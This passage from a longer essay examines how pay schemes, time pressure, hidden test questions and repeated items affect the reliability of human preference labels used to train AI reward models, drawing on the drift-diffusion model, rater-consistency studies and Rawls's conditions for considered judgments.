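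Breaks also cost money, and the pay scheme determines who pays for them. At the invented rate of $0.30 for a label that takes 72 seconds, a ten-minute break costs a rater $2.50 in lost earnings. Many raters paid this way would work through an optional break, and those who took it would tend to be those who could afford it. Any difference between their labels and everyone else's would therefore reflect the raters' finances as much as the effect of rest.

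A useful trial would assign paid breaks at random. Half the raters might stop for ten minutes after their second hour while the other half continued. Both groups would label the same items, and nobody would be pressed to make up the time. If the rested raters' labels moved back towards those from their first hour and the others' did not, the earlier drift was probably due to fatigue, which the break had reduced. If neither group's labels moved back, the raters had more likely learned something or settled into a habit, and a shorter session would not help.

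A limit on hours would do less to reduce distress, because 20 violent prompts can come in the first 40 minutes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose estimating a rater's recent exposure from the share of sensitive prompts among the items the rater has just handled. An employer could use the same figure to decide when to switch a rater to other work. The other work would have to pay the same, or raters would have a reason to stay with the violent prompts.

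## What a quick choice says about confidence

In 1951, Rawls required the judge to feel sure of the verdict, which he called certitude. A preference label doesn't record that feeling, but an employer often knows how long the label took. People tend to choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally, so a rater's speed might be a rough guide to how sure they were. That depends largely on whether the rater or someone else set the pace.

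### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists usually explain the link between choice and speed with the drift-diffusion model, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Roger Ratcliff. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version of it.

Suppose someone has to choose between an apple and a biscuit. They first take a moment to see what is on offer. Evidence then builds up from zero, towards a if it favours the apple and towards −a if it favours the biscuit. The total moves at an average rate v, which reflects how much more the person likes one than the other, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses as soon as the total reaches a or −a. Psychologists call a the bound, and more cautious people have a higher bound.

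If the noise has a standard size of one and the person prefers the apple (so v is positive), then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va)

"Correct" here means only that the choice matches the person's own preference. The function tanh climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.

The table applies the formulas to two invented items. The rater has a weak preference on the hard item and a strong one on the easy item, and halves the bound for both.

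| Item | Bound | Correct choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (v = 0.5) | 1.5 | 81.8% | 1.91 |
| Hard (v = 0.5) | 0.75 | 67.9% | 0.54 |
| Easy (v = 2) | 1.5 | 99.8% | 0.75 |
| Easy (v = 2) | 0.75 | 95.3% | 0.34 |

On the hard item, halving the bound cuts the decision time by about 72%, but the rater picks the answer they like less 32% of the time instead of 18%. On the easy item, it cuts the time by about 55%, and nearly all the choices are still correct. So haste adds the most errors when the rater has only a slight preference, which is probably the case for many moral comparisons.

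Piece-rate pay could plausibly lower the bound. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the model also describes someone who weighs better information against a steady cost of waiting. A piece rate adds to that cost because extra thinking time is unpaid.

Labels alone can't show whether raters have lowered their bounds. The formula for P(correct) is the Bradley-Terry formula with 2va in place of the difference in scores, and it depends only on the product of v and a. A careful rater with a mild preference (v = 0.5, a = 1.5) picks the preferred answer 82% of the time, and so does a hasty rater with a preference twice as strong (v = 1, a = 0.75). The careful rater takes four times as long, so a developer who also had their response times could tell them apart.

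### From snacks to long answers

Psychologists built the model for decisions that take seconds. When Li and colleagues fitted it to people choosing between foods, the bounds ranged from about 0.7 to 2.5, so the table's bound of 1.5 is realistic for food choices when time is measured in seconds. Nobody has established a realistic bound for choosing between two 500-word answers about a landlord's letter.

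The model also assumes that evidence comes in at a steady average rate. Someone looking at an apple and a biscuit sees both at once, but a rater usually reads all of answer A before starting answer B, and the decisive sentence may come last. A rater who reaches the bound halfway through may stop reading.

Reading time is another difficulty, because the model treats the time someone needs to take in the options as a fixed delay. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, point out that this delay may vary with the text in language tasks. A rater who reads 5% more slowly than another needs about 13 seconds more to read two 500-word answers. If the time spent deciding differs by only a second or two between easy and hard items, a log of total times will hardly show the difference. Deciding may also take longer when the texts are long, which would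 make the difference easier to detect, but that is a further assumption.

### What a timer does to the signal

When raters set their own pace and are about equally cautious, a quick choice tends to mean a strong preference. In the table, a rater with a bound of 1.5 averages 0.75 seconds on the easy item and 1.91 on the hard one. If a timer makes the same rater halve the bound, the times fall to 0.34 and 0.54, and the gap shrinks from about 1.2 seconds to 0.2. Small differences in how long people take to see the options can easily hide a gap that size. In one of the food datasets that Li and colleagues used, this delay ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 seconds across participants.

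Speed is an even less reliable sign of confidence when hurried and unhurried raters are mixed. The hurried rater decides the hard item in 0.54 seconds, faster than the unhurried rater decides the easy one. A program that used speed to measure strength of preference would wrongly assign the stronger preference to the hurried rater.

A strict deadline also forces some raters to choose before they have reached either bound. These choices are all made at the deadline, so they take the same time whether the rater was close to deciding or had no idea.

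Even without a timer, the time taken for a single label is weak evidence of the rater's confidence. On the hard item with a bound of 1.5, the standard deviation of the decision time is about 1.5 seconds, so the rater will sometimes finish faster than on a typical easy item. Speed becomes informative only when averaged over many labels.

### Learning from response times

Several researchers have tried to use response times to learn preferences from fewer labels. The idea is most promising for strong preferences, where a developer can learn little from labels alone. With a bound of 1.5, a rater with v = 2 picks the preferred answer 99.8% of the time, and one with v = 3 does so 99.99% of the time. A developer would need thousands of labels to tell these raters apart, but their mean decision times are 0.75 and 0.50. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, dividing the average choice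 by the average decision time gives v/a, the strength of the preference relative to the bound.

Li and colleagues tested this on three existing datasets, each with 31 to 42 people choosing between foods. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person and used it to simulate that person's answers, while a program searched for the person's favourite option within a limited total time. In all three datasets, the program made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. Each simulated choice ran until it reached the model's decision bound, so no individual choice was rushed. Li and colleagues also warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention varies.

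Sawarni and colleagues extended the idea to reward models. They proved that, for a simple kind of reward model, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but grows much more slowly when response times are added. They also trained a reward model for images, using choices and response times simulated with the drift-diffusion model. Adding the times clearly reduced its errors, but their method assumes that raters follow the drift-diffusion model, so the experiment can't show whether real raters do.

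Suppose that, of two answers to the man looking for his ex-wife, 70 raters slightly prefer A (v = 0.5) and 30 strongly prefer B (v = −2). With a bound of 1.5, about 57% of the labels go to A, but the average preference is (70 × 0.5 − 30 × 2) / 100 = −0.25, which favours B. Echenique and colleagues prove that, if everyone has the same bound, a developer can recover this average from anonymous choices and response times, even with only one label per rater. A developer may not want to use the average, though, because it gives more weight to people who feel strongly, and the 30 might be wrong.

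In a test of the method, 98 people chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The estimated balance between money and delay was scored against a target calculated from each person's own choices, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The method scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The estimate from choices alone was already good, but the method improved it, reducing the angular error from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6.

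The assumption of a shared bound is the weak point for commercial annotation, and Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between raters or over time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a reward model can't reliably adapt to a new kind of rater from labels alone but can if it also has response times. It makes a similar assumption by fixing the bounds at ½ and −½ for everyone. A rater who speeds up near the end of a quota would break both assumptions.

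### A test with real raters

The most relevant evidence comes from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), which used records of how long real people took to compare texts. Its method ranks comparisons by speed only within a group, such as one rater's labels, so it doesn't need a shared bound, and a naturally slow rater doesn't appear to have weak preferences about everything. The reward model is then trained to give larger score differences to the comparisons that the rater decided faster.

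With simulated choices and times, the method matched ordinary training with only 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried it on MultiPref, a dataset from 227 crowdworkers with four labels for each comparison. They compared times only within the same rater and between texts of similar length, but still found that response time was "not a useful signal" of how strong a preference was. They suggest that the workers' other tasks may have hidden the link, because the recorded times would also have included rating the strength of each preference, judging the answers on several qualities and giving reasons.

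Agreement between raters was more useful than response time. When Kaufmann and colleagues treated comparisons as clearer if more of their four labels matched, the reward model's score on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points. The model also reached the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. But measuring agreement requires several labels per comparison, while response time can be recorded with the first label for almost no extra effort.

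None of these experiments compared raters under a timer with raters without one, so the claim that a timer destroys the signal rests on the model and on common sense. A company could test it fairly easily, since most labelling software already records time stamps. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that researchers can recover response times from time stamps even in experiments that weren't designed to study them.

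### When the rater has to pick one

A rater with no preference still produces a label if the form offers only A and B. In the drift-diffusion model, v is then zero, the choice is random with equal odds, and the mean decision time is a², or 2.25 seconds with a bound of 1.5, which is longer than for either item in the table. The label looks the same as one from a rater who was sure, so a forced-choice label gives no evidence that the rater had the certitude Rawls required.

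Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem in surveys. People without an opinion often give an answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option can change the distribution of answers dramatically. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these people from those with a weak preference. If someone would choose A in 75% of contexts, their label gives the developer some information about what they prefer, and it can be reasonable to train on it. But a single forced choice records that label in the same way as one from a person with no view, which gives the developer no such information.

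Raters may decline to choose fairly often when they have the option. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, students could answer "none" instead of choosing one of the two responses. They chose A for 43% of their labels, B for 37% and "none" for 20%. The students had no quota to meet, so the rate of "none" answers may differ in commercial work.

The "none" option also helps distinguish conflicting preferences from missing ones. Agreement between the two students who judged each pair rises from 59% to 81% if "none" counts as compatible with either choice. So in more than half of the 41% of pairs on which the students differed, one student had a preference and the other didn't. If the form had required a choice, the student without a preference would have had to guess, and some of those pairs would have looked like agreement and others like direct conflict.

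"No preference" can mean several things. A rater comparing two summaries of a landlord's letter may find them equally clear. With the request for the ex-wife's address, the rater may not know whether a court will pass on documents, or may know this and still feel torn between the man's interests and the woman's. A developer could ignore the tie, send the factual question to a lawyer, and ask more people about the moral conflict, but only if raters had separate options such as "equally good", "I don't know enough" and "I can't decide".

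Offering annotators options such as a tie is not enough if the developer then discards those answers. Standard Bradley-Terry training needs a winner for each comparison. ResponseRank also discards ties, although Kaufmann and colleagues say ties could be evidence of a small difference. Discarding ties makes the dataset cleaner but removes some of the cases that people found hard.

Pay also affects how raters use these options. If "I can't decide" pays as much as a choice, a hurried rater can click it without reading anything. If it pays less, or if using it too often counts against them, raters will go back to guessing. Hourly pay without a speed target weakens both incentives.

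### Strength is not confidence

Many annotation forms have raters record how much better the chosen answer is, which can be mistaken for how confident they are. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose "a little better" in 44% of labels and "much better" in 36%. But a rater can be quite sure that one summary is a little clearer than the other. Another rater might think that answer B is much better if the ex-wife is hiding from the man, but be very unsure whether she is. To measure confidence, researchers have to ask raters how likely they think their choice is to be right, or how sure they feel of it.

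Asking raters how strong their preferences are has shown only a small benefit so far. MultiPref's crowdworkers marked each preference as slight or clear. When Kaufmann and colleagues used these answers in training, the benchmark score rose by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. They describe such self-reports as noisy and note that in some groups, too few labels differed in strength for the method to compare them. A question about confidence might do better or worse, and it would add a few seconds to every label, which matters to raters paid per label.

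### Being sure and being wrong

The drift-diffusion model gives developers a reason to be cautious about keeping only the labels that raters felt sure of, or only the quick ones. In the model, the choice and the decision time are statistically independent for a given rater, item and bound, so quick choices are no more accurate than slow ones. Speed helps to distinguish easy items from hard ones, but it doesn't show which labels on the hard items are correct.

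The problem is more serious when the evidence misleads. Suppose answer A contains an invented statistic, and its confident tone draws the rater towards it although answer B is better. The drift now favours A, so v is −0.5 for the better answer. A hasty rater with a bound of 0.75 picks B about 32% of the time, while a cautious rater with a bound of 1.5 picks it only 18% of the time, because the cautious rater waits for more of the same bad evidence. Extra time helps only if the rater uses it to do something different, such as looking up the statistic, which can reverse the drift.

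Filtering by confidence would also keep the label of a rater who glanced at the request for the address and felt sure, and drop the label of a rater who looked into it and still felt uneasy. To use certitude as Rawls did, a developer would have to check that the rater had examined the case before asking how sure they felt.

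## Whether raters give the same answer twice

Part of Rawls's stability condition concerns whether one judge decides the same way on different days. A developer can test this by showing a rater the same comparison again later. If the rater picks answer A on Monday and answer B a week later, neither label on its own is good evidence of what that rater thinks.

### Measuring retest consistency

Retest consistency is simply the share of repeated items that get the same answer. A rater who tossed coins would score about 50%, so researchers often correct for chance:

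corrected consistency = (observed share − chance share) ÷ (1 − chance share)

A rater who repeats 85% of their choices, where chance would give 50%, scores (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.7.

Researchers wait days before repeating a comparison, or at least show many other items in between, so that raters forget their first choice. They also swap the positions of the two responses, so a rater who always clicks on the left will choose a different response the second time and can be identified.

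*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) uses Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between stability (one person's labels over time), reproducibility (agreement between people) and accuracy (closeness to a known standard). Low stability harms reproducibility and accuracy, but high stability doesn't guarantee either. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, possibly without reading any of the answers.

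Most preference datasets can't be used to measure retest consistency because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the same person seldom rates the same output twice. Developers have little reason to buy repeat labels, which cost as much as labels on new comparisons and give the reward model less information. In *Consistency is Key*, a systematic review, Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) found that researchers who collect labels for language tasks seldom report how often people agree with themselves. Repeats also lengthen the job, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* cites Krippendorff's warning that this can make people careless and tired. If a rater answers differently on a repeat at the end of a long session, the change may partly reflect the session's length.

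### Scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets that allow a partial test. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers out of 100 by how much they like them. In PluriHarms, 100 people score prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers used software to find similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

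Neither percentage is a retest rate. In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In most of the others, the rater may have liked one answer better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues find that 55% of a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs are inconsistent. That figure is about the same whether the prompts are identical or only loosely alike. Much of the inconsistency probably comes from differences between the answers, because if it mainly reflected unstable opinions, identical prompts should produce fewer conflicts.

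PluriHarms raters never saw the same prompt twice. The 673 pairs of scores come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues think the two prompts in four of these pairs should get different scores. One such pair is a question about how to win the trust of children under 12 online and the same question about 14- to 16-year-olds. Each of the other three pairs is one request worded in two ways. For those three, 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. This is good evidence that wording affects judgments of harm, but it doesn't show how the same person would score the same prompt a week later.

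The real retests are 44 PRISM cases in which a rater scored the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt more than once. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Across the 44 cases, the scores differed by 35 points on average. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so we can't use them to estimate how often raters contradict themselves. We would also need to know in how many identical cases the scores stayed close.

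Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the causes themselves, without interviewing the raters. They attributed 25 cases to the lack of any opinion, 14 to an opinion formed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so they predictably put all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries under "no opinion". Only four of the 44 cases had ethical or political content, which is too few to support any conclusion about moral labels.

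### The 13-point gap

The most worrying result comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who report that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms judged content about 13 points less harmful than the others did, and that filtering them out flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent raters all lean the same way, pooling their labels would not remove the shift.

However, "consistent" has a different meaning in this part of the paper, where the measure involves no repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. Most raters' scores varied less within themes than chance would predict, which suggests that they were not answering at random.

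Suppose two raters score the same five prompts about self-harm (invented numbers). One gives 95, 100, 100, 95 and 100. The other separates mild requests from serious ones and gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If they use the scale the same way on other themes, the second rater will have a much lower measured consistency, even if both would give exactly the same five scores next month. The second rater also has a lower average, 60 against 98. So the measure can make lenient raters look unstable only because they distinguish between mild and serious requests.

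The size of the effect is also unclear. The 13 points are the gap between the less and more consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. It is also not obvious how the 18.6% follows from either count in the appendix, where Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly draw five raters per prompt and count 17 flipped verdicts when they use only the more consistent half and 11 when they use only the less consistent half.

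Neither dataset varied how much time people had, so even a sound version of these results would say nothing about haste.

### Choosing between kidney patients

Research on moral judgment offers cleaner retests. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. This choice has the same form as a preference label, and it is plainly a moral one. Each patient was described by a few facts, such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the facts and the patients' positions shuffled.

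Stability here means the share of a pair's showings on which a person chose the patient they chose more often for that pair. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who decided 20 showings by coin toss would average about 59%. In the larger of the two studies, which analyzed 52 people, stability was about 99% on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed and 86% to 88% on three pairs that divided people. By a rough calculation from the published averages, a participant would give the same answer to a divisive pair on two randomly chosen occasions about 80% of the time. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

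Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when the facts favored different answers. These participants may have been unusually conscientious, since about two thirds of the people who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions.

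Studies of other moral questions have found similar results. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research in which 8% to 20% of people reversed their answers to sacrificial dilemmas. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that answers to these dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality.

Labels on non-moral matters can be just as changeable. Abercrombie and colleagues found that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), by contrast, people rated how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating fell within one point of the original. That margin is generous, since two random ratings would fall within it about half the time, but raters who always stay within it are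 probably not guessing. The task may have been easier to repeat consistently because raters were comparing texts rather than stating a preference.

Neither kidney study found that haste made people change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. On the divisive pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds when they made their usual choice. Keswani and colleagues also found a modest link between longer thinking and less stable answers.

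This doesn't show that a timer would be harmless. Participants chose their own pace, and close decisions take longer and are easier to reverse, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. Keswani and colleagues also found a hint of the opposite. Among people whose answers varied, those who also changed how they weighed the facts from session to session answered faster than those whose weighting stayed the same. A choice between two short lists of facts, which typically took well under 15 seconds, is also a poor guide to what happens when a rater must rush through two 500-word answers.

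### What a changed answer means

A rater may change an answer because they had no opinion to begin with. This seems to be true of the greeting that was scored 10, 50 and 100, and a developer loses nothing by discarding such labels.

An opinion formed on the spot, by contrast, may depend on what the rater happens to think of. Another PRISM rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. If so, each score reflects something the rater cares about, but neither shows how the rater would weigh the two together. The same could easily happen with the man looking for his ex-wife, if a rater thinks of the children one day and of a violent marriage the next.

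Inattention can produce the same pattern. One chatbot only repeated the user's question, and a rater scored this answer 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The rater probably hadn't read the answer when giving it a 47. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. But a rater can pass a check and still skim an item ten minutes later, especially if the timer is running out.

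Some changes of answer are improvements. A rater might first favour helping the man and then, after a week, realise that the woman may have moved to escape him. Rawls would welcome this change. A developer who filtered out every rater with a low consistency score could lose the one who had thought hardest about the request.

Showing raters the same item a third time helps to tell these cases apart. A rater who changed their mind for a reason should usually keep the new answer, one who slipped once would usually return to the old answer, and one with no opinion would return to it about half the time. Asking raters for their reasons would also help.

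Reflection probably explains only a minority of changes. Rehren found that reconsidering in light of reasons did not easily explain changes in people's moral judgments. Keswani and colleagues are less sure. Some of their participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. This may be because they had learned what mattered to them or because they were tired and wanted to finish, and their choices would look the same in both cases.

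The best-supported explanation for why people change their answers to moral choices is that the decision was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact, and found that people changed their answers more often when their own weights put the two patients nearly level. A rater who keeps changing sides on the ex-wife's address may therefore have read everything and still be torn. Rawls still wouldn't count the label as a considered judgment, but more time might not make it more stable.

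### A retest with assigned time limits

To find out whether haste makes raters less consistent, researchers would have to assign the time limits themselves. The drift-diffusion model gives a rough idea of the likely effect. In the earlier invented example, an unhurried rater picks their preferred answer to the hard item 82% of the time, and a hurried one 68%. If the two choices are independent, the unhurried rater repeats their choice about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²) and the hurried one 56%. On the easy item, consistency falls from nearly 100% to 91%.

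Haste could also make raters more consistent. Raters with no time to read might all judge by length or tone, and would do the same the following week. An experiment that measured only consistency would then favour the shorter time limit, so some comparisons should include an error planted in the longer or more confident answer.

Suppose 100 raters judge the same 40 comparisons twice, two weeks apart (these numbers are also invented). For each rater, a computer randomly assigns ten comparisons to each row of the table.

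| First limit | Second limit | What the row is for |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 3 minutes | Consistency when raters hurry both times |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Consistency when they have time on both occasions |
| 3 minutes | 10 minutes | Which way labels move when raters get more time |
| 10 minutes | 3 minutes | Whether that movement comes from the time limit or from seeing the item again |

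If raters give the same answer twice less often with three minutes than with ten, haste is the cause, because the raters and comparisons are the same and the time limits were assigned at random. Each row has 1,000 repeated choices, enough to detect a difference of about five or six percentage points, or somewhat more once the analysis accounts for each rater's habits.

The mixed rows could show whether raters tend to shift in the same direction. Suppose that, given more time for the second rating, 15% of raters switch from helping the man to declining and 5% switch the other way. If the pattern reverses for raters given less time for the second rating, haste makes raters more willing to help him. If raters in both mixed rows shift towards declining, the two weeks they had to think about the request probably explain the change.

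The raters should earn an hourly wage and gain nothing by finishing early. The researchers should also record how long each rater takes, since someone given ten minutes may use only two. If every rater used the full limit, the work would take just under nine hours per person. At $15 an hour, the experiment would cost about $13,000 in wages.

### The cost of repeating 5% of items

Routine checks are cheaper. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and preferably in a different session. In their example, five raters produce 10,000 labels at $0.50 each. Repeating 5% of these adds 500 labels, which adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

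At $15 an hour, fifty cents pays for only two minutes of work. If a comparison takes five minutes, each label costs $1.25 in wages. The 500 repeats would then take about 42 hours and cost $625, which is still 5% of the $12,500 budget.

For that money, the project gets a fairly precise figure for its raters as a group. If they repeat 80% of their choices, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, or somewhat more with so few raters. Repeating 5% of items may not be enough to judge an individual. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which at 5% requires each rater to label 300 to 400 items. Even then, if a rater gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, their true consistency could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, though they are almost certainly not answering at random. Someone who joins a project for an afternoon and labels 30 comparisons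 would repeat only one or two, which reveals almost nothing about their consistency.

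## What a rater stands to gain or lose by a label

Under Rawls's first two conditions, the judge must neither suffer nor profit from deciding one way rather than the other. A rater paid a flat rate per label has a stake in finishing quickly but not in which answer they choose.

Hidden test questions give raters a stake in matching the answer their employer expects. This can affect the label, because a rater who disagrees with that answer has to decide whether to say so.

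Raters who gain by working quickly can also gain by choosing a particular answer if the alternative takes longer to submit. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a report on the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers, Cox (2026) describes instructions to escalate any task that raises safety concerns or contains personal information. The request for the ex-wife's address might well qualify. If a project paid by the item and escalating took two extra minutes, raters would have a financial reason to see nothing wrong with the request.

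### What care costs under a piece rate

Employers use hidden tests to make carelessness expensive. A simple model shows how expensive it has to be:

hourly earnings = 60 × (w − g(1 − p)L) / t

Here w is the pay per label, g is the share of items that are hidden tests, p is the rater's chance of passing a test, L is what the rater loses by failing one, and t is the time per label in minutes. The part in brackets is the average pay per label after penalties, and 60/t is the number of labels per hour.

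Suppose a label pays $0.50, 5% of items are tests, and failing one costs $5 (all numbers here are invented). A rater who takes one minute per label passes 75% of the tests, loses about six cents per label in penalties, and earns $26.25 an hour. A rater who takes four minutes passes 95% and loses about one cent per label, but finishes only 15 labels an hour and earns about $7.30.

| Penalty for failing a test | Hourly earnings at one minute per label | Hourly earnings at four minutes per label |
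|---|---|---|
| None | $30.00 | $7.50 |
| $5 | $26.25 | $7.31 |
| $20 | $15.00 | $6.75 |
| $32 | $6.00 | $6.30 |
| $40 | Nothing | $6.00 |

The penalty must reach about $32 before a careful rater earns as much as a hasty one, and at that point both are poorly paid. The employer would have to pay about $1.19 per label for the careful rater to earn $15 an hour. The penalty would then have to rise to $75, because in this example it must be about 63 times the pay for a label.

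Raters can also choose a pace between one and four minutes. If two minutes were enough to pass 88% of the tests, a two-minute rater would earn about $9.20 an hour with the $32 penalty, and the penalty would have to reach about $53 for the four-minute pace to pay as much as the two-minute one. More tests would allow a smaller penalty. If 20% of items were tests, a penalty of about $8 would make the one-minute and four-minute paces pay equally, but a fifth of the labels the employer bought would be for questions it could already answer.

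A penalty of $32 is more realistic than it sounds, because L includes lost work. A rater who could otherwise earn $15 an hour loses about $32 when locked out for a little over two hours, and far more if dismissed.

### When the penalty reaches the verdict

Raters can't tell which items are tests, so they have to treat every item as a possible test. This does little harm if the tests have clear answers. Suppose one summary of the landlord's letter gives the wrong rent. A rater who checks it against the letter will see the mistake and can expect the employer to have seen it too. The penalty for failing the test then gives the rater a reason to read carefully, but not to record an opinion they don't hold.

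The rater's incentives change if the employer scores raters against the majority on contested items. Suppose a rater thinks the man looking for his ex-wife should get help, but expects a 70% chance that most other raters will prefer the refusal. With a $32 penalty on 5% of items, choosing help costs $1.12 in expected penalties (0.05 × 0.7 × $32) and choosing refusal costs $0.48. The 64-cent difference is more than the 50 cents the label pays. The penalty was meant to make raters careful, but it means this rater is no longer immune from the consequences of the verdict.

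Majority scoring also makes agreement between raters less informative. If 55 of 100 raters favour refusal and all of them guess correctly which side is larger, all 100 may label for refusal. The result would look like the agreement among competent judges that Rawls wanted, although 45 raters would still disagree with the label.

Comparing workers with one another can improve factual work, so employers have a good reason to be tempted by it. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared ways of motivating people to analyse content on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. According to their summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers. Penalising workers for disagreeing with others raised the average by almost half a correct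 answer, and so did a method called the Bayesian truth serum.

Prelec designed the truth serum (*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, 2004) for questions with no checkable answer. It gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose raters predict on average that 30% will choose to help the man, and 40% do. Helping then scores well although it is the minority answer, and refusing scores badly because only 60% choose it, less than the predicted 70%. Prelec shows that the truthful answer has the highest expected score even for someone who expects to be in the minority.

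A rater's pay still depends on the label under this scheme, but the honest label is expected to earn the most. The scheme is hard to use for ordinary annotation because it needs many raters per item, and each has to make a prediction as well as a choice. Raters also have to believe that honesty pays, which is not obvious from the rules.

### Choosing tests for preference raters

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good hidden test has a clear answer and looks like the rest of the work. In their experiment, 90 people each chose the safer response in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were tests, and anyone who passed both earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For half the participants, the tests were ordinary comparisons with a clear answer. The others saw the same comparisons with an added instruction to select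 a particular response.

| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven items, if the person passed both tests | Accuracy if the person failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Comparison with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking tests separated better raters from worse ones slightly more clearly, though the groups were small. The experiment can't show that tests make people more careful, because nobody worked without them.

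In one of the instructed tests, participants had to mark which response was the safer reply to someone who wanted to make an ex feel bad on social media. The instruction told them to select the second response, which recommended posting hurtful comments. To earn the bonus, they had to give an answer that most of them presumably thought was wrong. The employer can discard that label, but it is an extreme case of raters choosing an answer because of pay.

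A less visible risk is that the method for finding ordinary tests could select some that penalise a rater for a reasonable choice. Liu, Cai and colleagues select the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most certain. For most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with the recorded human preference on more than 90% of the tenth of items it was most certain about, which still leaves room for unfair tests. If the reward model was trained on labels from hurried raters who shared a mistaken preference for confident answers, its tests could also penalise new raters for not sharing it. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts screen the selected tests, which would catch some of the unfair ones.

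Having experts check ordinary labels is expensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, estimate that on three of four preference datasets, an employer would have to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to judge reliably how often the rater was paying attention. So many checks are needed because many comparisons are close, and careful people disagree about them. An employer who could afford that many expert checks could have the experts do the labelling instead.

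They propose paying raters partly according to how consistently they answer repeated items. If a rater attends to a share η of items and guesses on the rest, then

chance of the same answer twice = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful raters who sometimes change their answer. With δ at 10%, a rater who attends to 95% of items repeats about 93% of their answers, and one who attends to 80% repeats 86%. Reliably telling those two apart would take more than 100 repeats each.

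This approach fits Rawls's first condition better than majority scoring, because neither answer is safer the first time a rater sees an item. The second time, a rater who recognises the item has a reason to repeat the old answer even after changing their mind. The formula also assumes that careless raters guess, so it fails to detect those who follow a fixed habit.

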